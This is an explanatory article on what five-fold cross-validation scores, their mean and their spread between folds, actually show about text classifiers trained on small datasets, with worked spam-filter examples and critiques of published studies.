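# Five-fold cross-validation on small text datasets: what it shows about the reliability of reported classifier results

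## How five-fold cross-validation works and why papers report it

Five-fold cross-validation estimates how well a machine-learning classifier will do on examples outside its training data. A researcher divides the labelled examples into five equal parts, trains the classifier five times, leaving out a different part each time, and scores each trained classifier on the part it has not seen. Papers usually give the average of the five scores as the main result, followed by their spread after a plus-or-minus sign. The method suits small datasets because every example is used for both training and testing. In research on text, authors who have already scored a classifier on a separate test set also report five-fold figures as evidence that the test score is reliable.

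### Training and testing a text classifier

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters do it with email, and other programs do it to tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones. Newer examples include two kinds of safety tool: jailbreak detectors, which flag messages that try to talk a chatbot out of its rules, and prompt-injection detectors, which flag instructions that an attacker has planted in the chatbot's input. The usual approach is supervised learning, in which people label a collection of texts by hand and an algorithm learns from that collection how to label new ones (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*).

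The learning procedure is the complete method for turning labelled texts into a classifier, including how it converts words into numbers, how it tunes its settings and which random seed it uses. A fitted model is the classifier produced by running that procedure on a particular set of texts. Changing the texts or the seed produces a different fitted model.

A model's score on its own training texts doesn't show how well it will classify new ones. A model that repeated the labels it had already seen would get a perfect score but could predict nothing about new data (scikit-learn user guide, *Cross-validation*). Researchers therefore set some texts aside before training, as a held-out test set, and score the finished model on them once. If they also want to compare settings, they need a third portion, the validation or development set.

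With only a few hundred texts, setting some aside for testing is a serious loss of training data. Jurafsky and Martin note that a test set taken from scarce data may also be too small to be representative. In a test set of 100 texts, each text changes the accuracy by one percentage point. Cross-validation avoids this trade-off by using each portion of the data in turn as the test set and training on the rest.

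### The five rounds

Take 500 messages, 250 of them spam and 250 ordinary.

1. Shuffle the messages and deal them into five folds of 100.
2. Set the first fold aside and run the whole learning procedure on the other 400 messages.
3. Score the resulting fitted model on the 100 messages in the first fold. It labels 88 of them correctly.
4. Start again from nothing with the second fold set aside, then the third, the fourth and the fifth. The new models label 91, 85, 92 and 84 messages correctly.
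5. Average the five scores: (88 + 91 + 85 + 92 + 84) / 5 = 88, a fold mean of 88.0%.

Each message has now been used once for testing and four times for training. None of the five fitted models was trained on all 500 messages.

In step 4, "from nothing" applies to preprocessing as well as to the model. If the procedure builds a vocabulary, weights words by how common they are or picks the most useful features, it must do so again in each round, using only the 400 training messages. The scikit-learn guide gives the same instruction for all preprocessing. If the held-out messages were included, information about them would reach the model during training, a fault known as leakage.

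Cross-validation can use more or fewer than five folds. Fewer folds mean smaller training sets, while more folds mean more training runs and smaller test sets. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses as many folds as there are texts, so each model is tested on a single text. According to the scikit-learn documentation, most authors prefer five or ten folds to leave-one-out.

Researchers also choose how to assign texts to folds. Stratified folds each have the same share of every class as the whole dataset, so in the example every fold would hold 50 spam messages and 50 ordinary ones. By default, scikit-learn stratifies when the model is a classifier. Grouped folds keep all texts from one author, conversation, template or source in the same fold. This is a harder test, because the model must work on authors or sources it hasn't learned from.

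### The scores

Accuracy is the share of texts that the model labels correctly, 88% in the first round above. It can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a company's pies. A program that labelled every tweet "not about pie" would be 99.99% accurate but would find none of the 100.

Precision and recall measure performance on one class, usually the one the classifier is meant to find. Suppose the first model catches 42 of the 50 spam messages in its fold and wrongly flags 4 of the 50 ordinary ones, which gives the 88 correct labels. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, here 42 of 46, or 91%. Recall is the share of spam messages that the model flags, here 42 of 50, or 84%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), or 0.875 in this example. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the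 two numbers, so a high F1 requires both high precision and high recall.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so a class of twenty texts counts as much as a class of two thousand. The F1 for ordinary messages in this example is 0.885, so the macro-F1 is 0.88.

Many classifiers give each text a number, such as an estimated probability of spam, and flag the text if that number passes a threshold. ROC-AUC evaluates these numbers without fixing the threshold. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, define it as the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of negative texts wrongly flagged, over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random spam message gets a higher number than a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

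The fold SD is the standard deviation of the five fold scores, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the fold mean. NumPy, the numerical library that much Python code uses, computes that average by dividing by the number of scores by default, whereas the usual formula for estimating a spread from a sample divides by one fewer. With five scores, the second method gives a figure about 12% larger, so two authors can report different SDs from identical folds. The scikit-learn guide uses the NumPy default in its example, which runs five folds on a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers and prints an accuracy of 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Many results tables report a mean and standard deviation in this way.

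### How small the datasets are

Five hundred texts is a realistic size. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, a paper that argues for splitting small datasets many times over, collected well-known datasets in several fields to show how little data researchers often have. Their language datasets, in order of size, are these:

| Dataset | Items | Task | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
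| ACI-Bench | 207 | writing a clinical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient | 237 |
| SuperGLUE (four of its parts) | 306–2,767 | assorted tests of language understanding | 3,773 |
| CUAD | 510 | finding important clauses in contracts | 573 |
| SciDTB | 798 | mapping the structure of scientific abstracts | 77 |
| PubMedQA (expert-labelled part) | 1,000 | answering yes, no or maybe to biomedical questions | 2,542 |
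| SciFact | 1,409 | checking scientific claims against the literature | 1,254 |
| MTS-Dialog | 1,701 | summarising doctors' conversations with patients | 179 |

Not all of these are classification tasks, and the citation counts (Google Scholar, November 2026) are for whole datasets, but the sizes are typical. Eve and colleagues looked at OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning data, and found that more than half of the datasets in the top fifth by use have fewer than 1,000 examples. Human labelling is slow, and in fields like medicine or law the labellers have to be experts.

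Safety data is also scarce. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tests its prompt-injection detectors on data that includes a standard set of 116 samples, 339 harmless messages for measuring false alarms, and 352 samples from a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests to AI agents.

### Two uses of the five scores

Some papers report the fold mean as their main result and have no held-out test set. In *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding*, Tamanna, Uddin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that sorts the sentences of software bug discussions into types such as "bug reproduction" and "social conversation". They ran stratified ten-fold cross-validation on each of two collections, of 4,330 and 4,241 sentences. They chose it for the standard reasons that a single test set might be unrepresentative, for instance by missing some of the rare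 types, and that averaging over ten test portions reduces the effect of one unlucky draw. On the first collection, their best stand-alone model reached an average F1 of 0.67, weighted by class size, compared with 0.61 for the earlier method they wanted to beat.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that if every text is used for testing, researchers cannot read any of them for ideas about features without looking at test data. As a compromise, they recommend setting aside a fixed test set, leaving it unread, and running cross-validation inside the training set while developing the classifier.

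Some papers also publish cross-validation scores beside the test score as a supplementary check. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a detector of jailbreak attempts by medical students, using five folds on 2,021 training prompts and a separate test on 281. It states that the results "remain robust, as supported by cross-validation outcomes". A margin of error can also be calculated from the test set alone. *SeaAlert* (Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) evaluates classifiers that sort simulated maritime radio messages into four levels of urgency, using 281 held-out messages. One classifier got 68% right, with a 95% confidence interval from 62.6% to 73.0%, calculated by randomly resampling the test predictions 1,000 times and recomputing the accuracy each time.

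*Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), a study of sentence types in fiction, uses a looser version of the supplementary check. After a test on 660 sentences, it runs five-fold cross-validation on the full sample of 3,300 "to obtain more robust estimates". The best model's macro-F1 across the folds is 0.9473 ± 0.0129, which the paper describes as "notably stable". The two results are not independent evidence, because the full sample includes the test sentences.

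Neither use of cross-validation is universal. Eve and colleagues cite a survey of systematic reviews covering 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used cross-validation. Researchers who run it are therefore often being more careful than others in their field.

### The inference behind the supplementary check

When cross-validation is the main result, it supports the fairly modest claim that this learning procedure scores about this well on data like this. When it is a supplementary check, the claim is bigger and the reasoning behind it usually goes unstated. Suppose the final spam classifier, trained on all 500 messages, reaches 89% accuracy on a separate test set, and the paper adds that five-fold cross-validation on the training messages gave 88.0%, with a small fold SD. Readers are supposed to conclude that the 89% is reliable, but that conclusion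 depends on four premises.

1. The fold mean estimates what the authors reported. The 89% belongs to one fitted model, trained on 500 messages. The 88.0% is an average over five other fitted models, each trained on 400.
2. The fold SD is an error bar. The figure after the plus-or-minus sign has to indicate how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value.
3. The score means the same in the folds as in the test set. An F1 of 0.9 where half the messages are spam has to be comparable with an F1 of 0.9 where few are.
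4. The held-out texts stand in for new texts. Doing well on a fold has to be good evidence of doing well on the messages that the classifier will meet in use.

The four can fail separately, and high, closely bunched fold scores are compatible with the failure of any of them.

Some authors rely very heavily on the fourth. Ali, Noor and Tumrani (2026), in *SiNFluD*, collected 4,451 literal and figurative expressions in Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India, and ran cross-validation specifically to evaluate the new dataset's reliability. The five fold accuracies lay between 90.18% and 91.03%. They concluded from this narrow range that the data are "well-balanced and sufficiently representative". But all five folds came from the same books and websites and were labelled by the same two annotators, so their accuracies would be similar whether or not the collection resembles Sindhi writing in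 general.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) tested whether their detectors of machine-written text worked beyond the kind of data they were trained on. The detectors did well on that kind of data, with an F1 of 0.9734 on one benchmark collection and 0.8025 on another, but performance fell sharply on texts from other domains and other text generators.

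## What the average of the five scores estimates

The spam classifier in the running example scored 89% on a separate test set and averaged 88.0% across the five folds. These figures estimate different accuracies because they come from different models.

### Three accuracies

Every fitted model has a true accuracy, which is the chance that it correctly labels a new text from the same source as the dataset. Write this as acc(f) for a model f. A test set can only estimate it. The model is the output of a learning procedure L, which takes a training set D and a random seed s, so f = L(D, s). In the spam example there are three accuracies to keep apart:

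| Quantity | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | acc(f), with f = L(D, s) | the final model, trained on the authors' own 500 messages |
| Procedure accuracy at 500 | A(500) = E[acc(L(D₅₀₀, s))] | the average model that the procedure produces from 500 messages |
| Procedure accuracy at 400 | A(400) = E[acc(L(D₄₀₀, s))] | the average model that it produces from 400 messages |

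The E stands for an average over all training sets of that size that the researchers might have collected, and over all seeds. Eve and colleagues define the target of a benchmark as this average. The model accuracy depends on chance, because a different 500 messages would have produced a different model, while the procedure accuracies are fixed numbers. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) makes the same distinction formally, treating a fitted model's error as a random variable and the algorithm's average error as a constant.

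Someone about to install the spam filter needs to know acc(f), while a researcher recommending the method to people who will train it on their own messages needs to know A(500).

On average, the fold mean equals A(400). In the first round, the model is not trained on the 100 held-out messages, so its expected score on them is its true accuracy. Averaged over the training sets of 400 that might have come up, that accuracy is A(400). The same holds for the other four rounds, and the mean of five scores with the same expected value also has that expected value, even when the scores are related to one another. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the general version and adds that the result describes the algorithm, not necessarily the model trained on the full dataset.

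The distance between the fold mean and the accuracy of the final model therefore has three parts:

fold mean − acc(f) = [fold mean − A(400)] − [A(500) − A(400)] − [acc(f) − A(500)]

- fold mean − A(400) is noise, from which messages the authors collected and how they fell into folds.
- A(500) − A(400) is what the procedure gains from 100 more training messages.
- acc(f) − A(500) is training instability, the amount by which this particular model turned out better or worse than the procedure's average.

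Suppose A(400) is 87.5% and A(500) is 88.0%, but the final model's true accuracy is only 86.0% because its training set was unlucky. A fold mean of 88.0% is then an excellent estimate of the training procedure's average accuracy, but it is two points too high for that model.

### Why the fold mean follows the procedure and not the model

The fold mean may not reflect that bad luck, even though each fold model learned from 400 of the same 500 messages. If the 500 were misleading, one might expect all five scores to drop.

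For one kind of model, this hope fails completely. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023), in *Cross-Validation: What Does It Estimate and How Well Does It Do It?*, studied ordinary least squares, which fits a straight-line relation between some features and a numerical outcome by minimising the squared errors. They assumed that the true relation is linear and that the noise in the outcomes is Gaussian with constant variance. Under those assumptions they proved that, for given features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. The argument goes like this:

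1. Least squares splits the noise in the outcomes into two parts. One part happens to look like something the features could explain, and the fit absorbs it into the coefficients. The rest stays behind as residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted line.
2. The true error of the fitted model depends only on the absorbed part, because that is what pushes the coefficients away from their correct values.
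3. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. To see this, add any exact linear function of the features to all the outcomes. Every fold model adjusts its coefficients to match, and the errors on the held-out points don't change. So nothing that the full fit could absorb has any effect on the estimate.
4. With Gaussian noise, the absorbed part and the residuals are independent. The estimate therefore carries no information about how unlucky the fit was.

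Bates and colleagues restate the theorem to say that if the features stay the same but new outcomes are collected, cross-validation on the new data estimates the original model's error exactly as well as cross-validation on the original data does.

Cross-validation therefore has a smaller expected squared error as an estimate of the average error for those features than as an estimate of the error of the model in hand. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the average error for those features and the average over all training sets become nearly the same, and the correlation between the estimate and the model's own error approaches zero. In a simulation with 100 examples and 20 features, Bates and colleagues found that this correlation was below 1%, while the estimate's correlation with the average error of the fold models was 8.5%. The same result holds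 for the bootstrap, and for a single split into training and test data if the final model is retrained on all the data.

The proof covers only least squares, so Bates and colleagues relied on simulations for logistic regression, a standard method for classifying texts. The correlation was small but larger than for least squares, and the estimate was slightly more precise for the procedure than for the model. When they tried ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting, the correlation rose to as much as 15%. They guess that a model that overfits less leaves the held-out data "fresher". Most text classifiers use some shrinkage, so a fold mean may be slightly informative about the particular model, but these results give no reason to expect much. The results don't cover fine-tuned language models.

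The theorem also cannot extend to every classifier. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026) show in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* that in some contrived classification problems, leaving out a fold changes the model's true error by 25 percentage points on average, yet the cross-validation estimate always equals the final model's error.

The gap between a model's performance and the average performance of its training procedure matters more when training is less stable. If the number of features stays fixed while the data grow, this gap shrinks faster than the noise in the estimate, and one can ignore it. That reasoning doesn't apply to small text datasets, since 500 messages can easily contain several thousand different words.

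### Training on 400 texts instead of 500

More training data usually helps, so A(400) is usually below A(500), and the fold mean is on average slightly too low as an estimate for a model trained on all 500 examples. Statisticians call this the pessimistic bias of cross-validation. In the simulations by Bates and colleagues, which used ten folds, the bias ranged from half a percentage point to about two points. With 100 examples and 20 features, for instance, logistic regression had a true average error of 28.7%, and cross-validation estimated it at 30.4%.

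Suppose the error falls with the number of training texts n roughly as a + b/n, the form that Bates and colleagues assume when they correct for the bias. With k folds the bias is then b/(n(k − 1)), so five folds give b/(4n) and ten folds give b/(9n), less than half as much. For 500 texts and five folds, the formula gives a bias one fifth as large as the drop in error from 200 to 400 training texts. An author can measure that drop by training on subsets.

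*Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) gives such a learning curve for sorting one person's email by type. It uses 722 emails and five folds, grouped by thread. One classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which weight each word by how often it occurs in the email and how rare it is elsewhere. The other is a small open language model, Qwen3.5-4B, that Lucca fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

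| Training emails per fold | TF-IDF accuracy | TF-IDF macro-F1 | Fine-tuned model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.688 | 0.329 | 0.634 |
| 100 | 0.738 | 0.379 | 0.665 |
| 200 | 0.763 | 0.413 | 0.745 |
| 300 | 0.780 | 0.443 | 0.758 |
| 400 | 0.789 | 0.511 | 0.744 |
| 500 | 0.789 | 0.543 | 0.733 |
| all (about 578) | 0.799 | 0.565 | 0.734 |

The TF-IDF classifier gained 2.6 points of accuracy between 200 and 400 emails, so the formula predicts that going from 400 to 500 emails will add 0.5 points and going from 400 to 578 will add 0.8. The measured gains were zero and 1.0. Going from 578 to all 722 emails should add roughly 0.4 points, which is the bias in the bottom row. This bias hardly matters here, because the sampling noise of an accuracy near 80% on 722 emails is about 1.5 points.

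Training set size matters more for macro-F1, which rose by 3.2 points between 400 and 500 emails while accuracy did not change. The inbox contained only 8 offers and 10 spam emails, so each additional example of a rare type has a large effect. *PromptShield* (2025), which fine-tuned a detector of prompt injections, found a similar difference between metrics. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 training prompts raised its ROC-AUC only from 0.981 to 0.998, but the share of attacks it caught at very low false-alarm rates improved much more.

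The fine-tuned model in Lucca's study did worse with 500 emails than with 300, though that may be noise. The bias is usually pessimistic, but if a procedure really does get worse with more data, its fold mean will be too high.

The steepness of the learning curve depends on the task. In *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification*, Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise ten diagnoses in hospital discharge notes, using 100 to 10,000 notes for training and 5,000 for testing. They drew each training set ten times. For all ten diagnoses, 600 notes were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy that 10,000 notes gave, while 100 to 300 were often too few. The curves differed considerably even though the source of notes and the method were the same. They were steeper when the notes contained more words that strongly predicted the diagnosis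 and fewer that added only noise. Clinical studies typically label 200 to 500 documents, a range in which the curves are still rising.

Other curves are almost flat. The detector in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) passed 95% accuracy with 50 training examples, and a fifth fewer would make little difference. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), more training data brought no consistent improvement, and the types of attack in the training set mattered more than its size. A learning curve measures the effect of adding more texts of the same kind, so it can't be used to predict the effect of adding a missing kind.

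### Prompted models

Many classifiers now involve no training on the dataset. A researcher writes an instruction such as "Answer yes if this message is spam", sends it to a large language model with each message, and records the answers.

In this case, the four training folds go unused and the same classifier labels every fold, so the mean of the five scores is the classifier's accuracy on all 500 messages. If it labels 88, 91, 85, 92 and 84 messages correctly, the total is 440 out of 500 and the mean is 88.0%. Reshuffling the messages would change the five scores but not their mean. The model accuracy, A(500) and A(400) are equal, so there is no bias and no difference between the model's accuracy and the procedure's.

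Nachum and colleagues use as their baseline a learner that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier. The number of mistakes then follows a binomial distribution, as with coin tosses, and the estimate's expected squared error is p(1 − p)/n for any number of folds, where p is the true error rate and n is the number of examples. For 500 messages and an error rate of 12%, the typical error is about 1.5 percentage points. This formula no longer holds once the procedure learns anything from the data. They also study a rule that learns only which of two labels is more common. When the labels are random, the estimate's expected squared error grows with the square root of the number of folds.

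A paper that reports five-fold results for a fixed prompt is reporting one test on 500 texts. That test can be good evidence, and better than most small test sets, but the folds add nothing to it. If the prompt includes worked examples from the four training folds, or if the author uses those folds to pick the best of several prompts in each round, then there is a learning procedure, and the fold mean estimates its performance. If the author rewrote the prompt after reading its mistakes on all 500 texts, those texts are no longer a fair test, even if they are divided into folds.

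### Models retrained on all the data

After cross-validation, authors usually discard the five fold models and train a sixth on the whole dataset. This is sensible, since the sixth has the most training data. But the folds cannot be used to test it, because it was trained on every text in them. Without a separate test set, the paper therefore contains no direct measurement of the released model's performance. The fold mean estimates how well models trained by this procedure usually perform, and the reader has to assume that the sixth model is typical.

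The same applies to a single split if researchers test a model trained on 80% of the data and then retrain it on the full dataset. Bates and colleagues show that the margin of error calculated from the test portion is then slightly too narrow for the retrained model, though in their simulations the effect was too minor to matter in practice.

The fold mean has no such gap for a classifier that keeps all five models, instead of training a sixth, and picks one at random to label each new text. This classifier's accuracy is the average of the five models' accuracies, which the fold mean estimates without bias. Theorists have studied it for that reason, but hardly anyone deploys it.

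### Fine-tuning and random seeds

Fine-tuning a language model involves chance even when the training texts are fixed, because the random seed sets the starting values of any new weights and the order of the texts. A(500) averages over seeds as well as training sets, but the released model comes from one seed.

The average can differ greatly from the performance of a single model, because fine-tuning sometimes fails outright. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to predict star ratings from 3,000 reviews at a time. It usually learned well, but some runs ended with very low scores, which pulled the average down to a value that matched neither the successful runs nor the failed ones. An author who has confirmed on a test set that a model is one of the good ones should expect it to do better than the fold mean. With only a single split, though, the author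 might never have learned that the procedure sometimes fails.

This kind of instability also affects the choice between fine-tuning a small model and prompting a large one. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) found that the small model needed up to about 100 labelled texts to beat the large one, and significantly more when the comparison took the variation between runs into account.

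Many scripts use the same random seed in all five rounds, so the mean score estimates how well the training procedure performs with that seed. Using a different seed in each round requires no extra training runs, and the mean then also averages over some of the variation between seeds.

### When the fold mean and the test score agree

If the separate test set held 200 messages, the 89% is a direct and unbiased estimate of acc(f), with a sampling error of about 2.2 points. The 88.0% estimates A(400), with a sampling error of at least about 1.5 points. Even if nothing is wrong and the three accuracies are identical, two such figures will typically differ by two or three points, so their agreement to within one point is partly luck.

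If the authors had saved the wrong model, drawn a test set much easier than their training data, or hit one of the failed runs that Eve and colleagues saw, the two figures would probably have been far apart, so the agreement makes these problems unlikely. It also supports the claim that other people who use the same training procedure on similar data will get similar results. Of the two figures, the fold mean is better evidence for that claim.

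Whether the agreement makes the 89% more certain depends on how much retraining changes the model. If retraining barely changes it, then acc(f), A(500) and A(400) are nearly equal, and the fold mean is in effect a second measurement of the same number, based on 500 more messages. If retraining changes it a lot, the fold mean is only weak evidence of this model's accuracy. The agreement doesn't show which is true, because an unstable procedure will also produce two similar figures some of the time. Retraining with several seeds and training subsets, and scoring every model on the same test set, would show how much the model changes.

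A disagreement between cross-validation and test scores is also hard to interpret. Lucca's TF-IDF classifiers scored 0.799 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.733 on a fixed test set of 135 emails, but Lucca warns that the two scores must not be compared. The features, training set sizes and test emails all differed. The gap of 6.6 points may not indicate a problem, because the 95% interval for the test score, 0.653 to 0.801, includes the cross-validation score.

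Nguyen and colleagues called a jailbreak detector for medical students robust based on cross-validation. The average of the five scores estimates how well detectors trained the same way on about 1,600 prompts perform. The evidence about the detector itself comes from the test on 281 prompts. A detector that got 90% of those right would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, and cross-validation narrows that margin only if retraining hardly changes the detector.

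## What the spread between folds measures

The five fold scores in the spam example, 88, 91, 85, 92 and 84 correct out of 100, have a fold SD of 3.5 points (3.2 with NumPy's default formula). Scores on different sets of 100 messages vary by about 3 points even if the classifier never changes. A small fold SD is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is stable, though many readers take it to mean that different training texts, folds or seeds would have given much the same result.

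### Where the variation comes from

Sampling noise comes from which texts the researchers collected. Another 500 messages from the same source would include a few more or fewer hard ones. Split noise comes from how the collected messages are divided into folds. Reshuffling them gives five new scores and usually a slightly different mean. Training instability comes partly from the training texts and partly from the random seed, which affects results even when the texts stay the same.

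The differences between five folds reflect these sources very unequally:

| Source | How to measure it directly | What it adds to the differences between folds |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Collect new datasets | Usually the largest part, because each fold is a different small test set. Peculiarities of the whole dataset affect all five folds and don't show |
| Split noise | Reshuffle and rerun all five rounds | Unknown, because one run has only one shuffle |
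| Training instability | Train on separate datasets and score every model on one large test set | Some, but any two fold models share three quarters of their training texts, which makes them more alike |
| Seed effects | Retrain on the same texts with new seeds | Mostly hidden if the script uses one seed for all five rounds, otherwise mixed in with the rest |

A large language model with a fixed prompt has no training instability, so all the difference between its five fold scores is sampling noise.

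### The spread that chance predicts

The binomial formula for a fixed classifier also applies to a single fold. For an accuracy of 88% and folds of 100 examples, it gives a standard deviation of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or 3.25 points. The fold SD in the example is 3.5 points, so chance alone accounts for nearly all of it. The same classifier would have an SD of 4.6 points with folds of 50 and about 1.0 with folds of 1,000.

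Subtracting the variance expected from chance leaves 12.5 − 10.6 = 1.9, which would correspond to real differences between the five models with a standard deviation (SD) of about 1.4 points. But five scores are too few to estimate an SD well. If the scores behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, which is roughly true here, the 95% range for the underlying SD is 2.1 to 10.2 points. If a classifier's fold scores vary only by chance, their SD will fall between 1.1 and 5.4 points in 95% of datasets.

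Suppose the true accuracies of the five models have an SD of 2 points. That is a lot of instability for a filter with 88% accuracy, but it raises the expected fold SD only from 3.25 to 3.8 points. The fold SD would exceed 5.4 points about 9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a stable classifier, so an author would rarely notice the instability from the five scores.

A large training failure does show up in the fold SD. If training had collapsed in the fifth round and the model had got 51 messages right, the SD would have been about 17 points, which is too large to be due to chance. Larger folds make smaller problems detectable too. With 2,000 texts in each fold, chance accounts for only 0.7 points, so an instability of 2 points would stand out. Datasets of a few hundred texts are too small for this, so a small fold SD on one of them is almost no evidence of stability.

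### A narrow spread read as good data

Ali and colleagues took the narrow range of accuracies across their five folds as evidence that their dataset of Sindhi expressions was sound. With 4,451 texts, each fold has about 890. At an accuracy of 90.6%, the expected standard deviation between folds from chance alone is 0.98 points, but their five scores have a standard deviation of 0.31 points.

They also ran ten folds, of about 445 texts each:

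| | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest fold | Range | Fold SD | SD predicted by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds | 90.56% | 90.18%, 91.03% | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Ten folds | 90.34% | 89.34%, 91.12% | 1.78 | 0.67 | 1.40 |

Ali and colleagues report ten-fold scores that span twice the range of their five-fold scores, yet describe the ten-fold scores as more consistent and suggest that the larger training sets made the classifier generalise more reliably. A wider range is expected with ten folds, because halving the size of a test fold multiplies its sampling noise by about 1.4, and the highest and lowest of ten scores tend to lie further apart than the highest and lowest of five. Neither range is evidence about the quality of the data.

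Both spreads are well below what chance predicts. Even a perfectly stable classifier on a perfectly representative dataset would show the sampling noise of its test folds, so good data cannot explain this. If the folds were independent, an SD of 0.31 or less would occur less than 2% of the time. Also, no whole number of correct answers out of 890 or 891 gives 90.55%, 90.62%, 90.18% or 91.03%, so at least four of the five scores are not simple accuracies on one fold of the final dataset. They might be averages over several shuffles, which would narrow the spread. A fold SD far below the chance level is a reason to ask how the authors calculated the scores.

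### Seed effects on fixed folds

Researchers in text classification have known for a decade that training the same model on the same folds can give different results. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wallace (2015) studied a popular kind of neural network that slides small filters along the words of a sentence. They complained that most earlier work reported only mean accuracy from cross-validation, although training these networks involves a lot of chance. To measure the effect of chance alone, they ran ten-fold cross-validation 100 times on each of nine datasets, keeping the folds and settings fixed and changing only the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and which connections were dropped.

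On CR, a collection of customer reviews, the average of the ten-fold means was 83.92%, and individual runs ranged from 82.95% to 84.56%. On Irony, a collection of Reddit comments labelled as ironic or not, the average ROC-AUC was 0.671 and the runs ranged from 0.656 to 0.690. These were the widest ranges among the nine datasets. On Subj, which separates subjective sentences from objective ones, the range was only half a point.

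Each of these figures is already an average of ten scores, so two groups running identical code on identical folds of CR could publish means 1.6 points apart. Replacing one set of ready-made word vectors with another changed the CR average by only 0.4 points. But a range grows with the number of runs, so 1.6 points overstates the typical difference. The set-up implies that the CR range covers all 100 repetitions, though the caption reads only "multiple runs". If it does, the SD of the means is about 0.3 points. Sampling noise would be larger, about 0.6 points for 84% accuracy on 4,000 sentences.

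One round of cross-validation cannot show this variation, because each fold is scored by only one model. Repeating the runs with new seeds on fixed folds shows seed effects, but not sampling noise or split noise, because the texts, folds and training sets stay the same.

### What repeated splitting can remove

Researchers who want a steadier estimate can split the data many times and average the results. Suppose that K random splits each hold out a fifth of the texts. Write σ² for the variance of the score from a single split, and τ for the covariance between the scores from two splits, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Eve and colleagues take the variance of the average from a 2003 paper by Nadeau and Bengio. It can be written as

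variance of the average = τ + (σ² − τ)/K

The part (σ² − τ)/K shrinks as the number of splits grows. The part τ doesn't, because all the splits reuse the same 500 messages, and reshuffling them can't show what a different 500 would have looked like.

Nadeau and Bengio suggested approximating τ by σ² times the share of texts held out, which is exact if retraining never changes which texts the classifier gets wrong. For the spam filter, σ is 3.25 points and the share is one fifth, so the noise that remains however many random splits are averaged is √(0.2 × 3.25²) = 1.45 points. An accuracy measured once on all 500 messages has the same sampling noise. Averaging five random splits would leave 1.95 points of noise, 20 splits 1.6 and 100 splits 1.5.

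Five-fold cross-validation tests every message exactly once and, if the classifier is this stable, reaches 1.45 points with only five training runs. Five independent random splits would on average leave a third of the messages untested and test others two or three times.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, put this on a general footing. They divide the variance of a cross-validation estimate into two parts. Sampling variance is how much the estimate would change from dataset to dataset if researchers could average it over every possible assignment to folds. Split noise is how much it changes between assignments when the dataset stays the same. Running five-fold cross-validation R times with new shuffles gives

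variance = sampling variance + (split noise of one run)/R

Repetition therefore reduces only the split noise. O'Connell and Speiser also show why this noise is usually small. Each text affects the estimate through its own score when it is held out and through the models it helps to train. In five-fold cross-validation, every text is tested once and used for training four times, however the texts are shuffled. Shuffling changes only which texts share a fold, and for most models this has little effect.

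They checked the theory with simulated data. Each example had two numerical features and a yes-or-no outcome, and the model predicted the probability of "yes" by averaging the outcomes of nearby training examples. They measured performance by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and repeated the experiment on 100,000 datasets. These are the results for datasets of 500 examples:

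| Method | Total variance (millionths) | Split noise (millionths) | Split noise as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fold | 55.2 | 4.5 | 8% |
| Five-fold | 51.0 | 0.64 | 1.3% |
| Ten-fold | 50.6 | 0.25 | 0.5% |
| Ten random splits, each testing on 10% | 74.4 | 23.9 | 32% |

The five-fold estimate has a total standard deviation of 0.0071, and the random choice of folds alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.0008. Averaging over unlimited reshuffles would reduce the total from 0.00714 to 0.00709. For ROC-AUC in the same simulation, the choice of folds accounts for 1.8% of the variance.

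Some authors repeat five-fold cross-validation and report the standard deviation of the means across repeats. In this simulation, that figure would be about 0.0008, one ninth of the true uncertainty. O'Connell and Speiser warn that the spread of repeated runs on one dataset estimates only the noise from how the data are split, so it cannot serve as a standard error.

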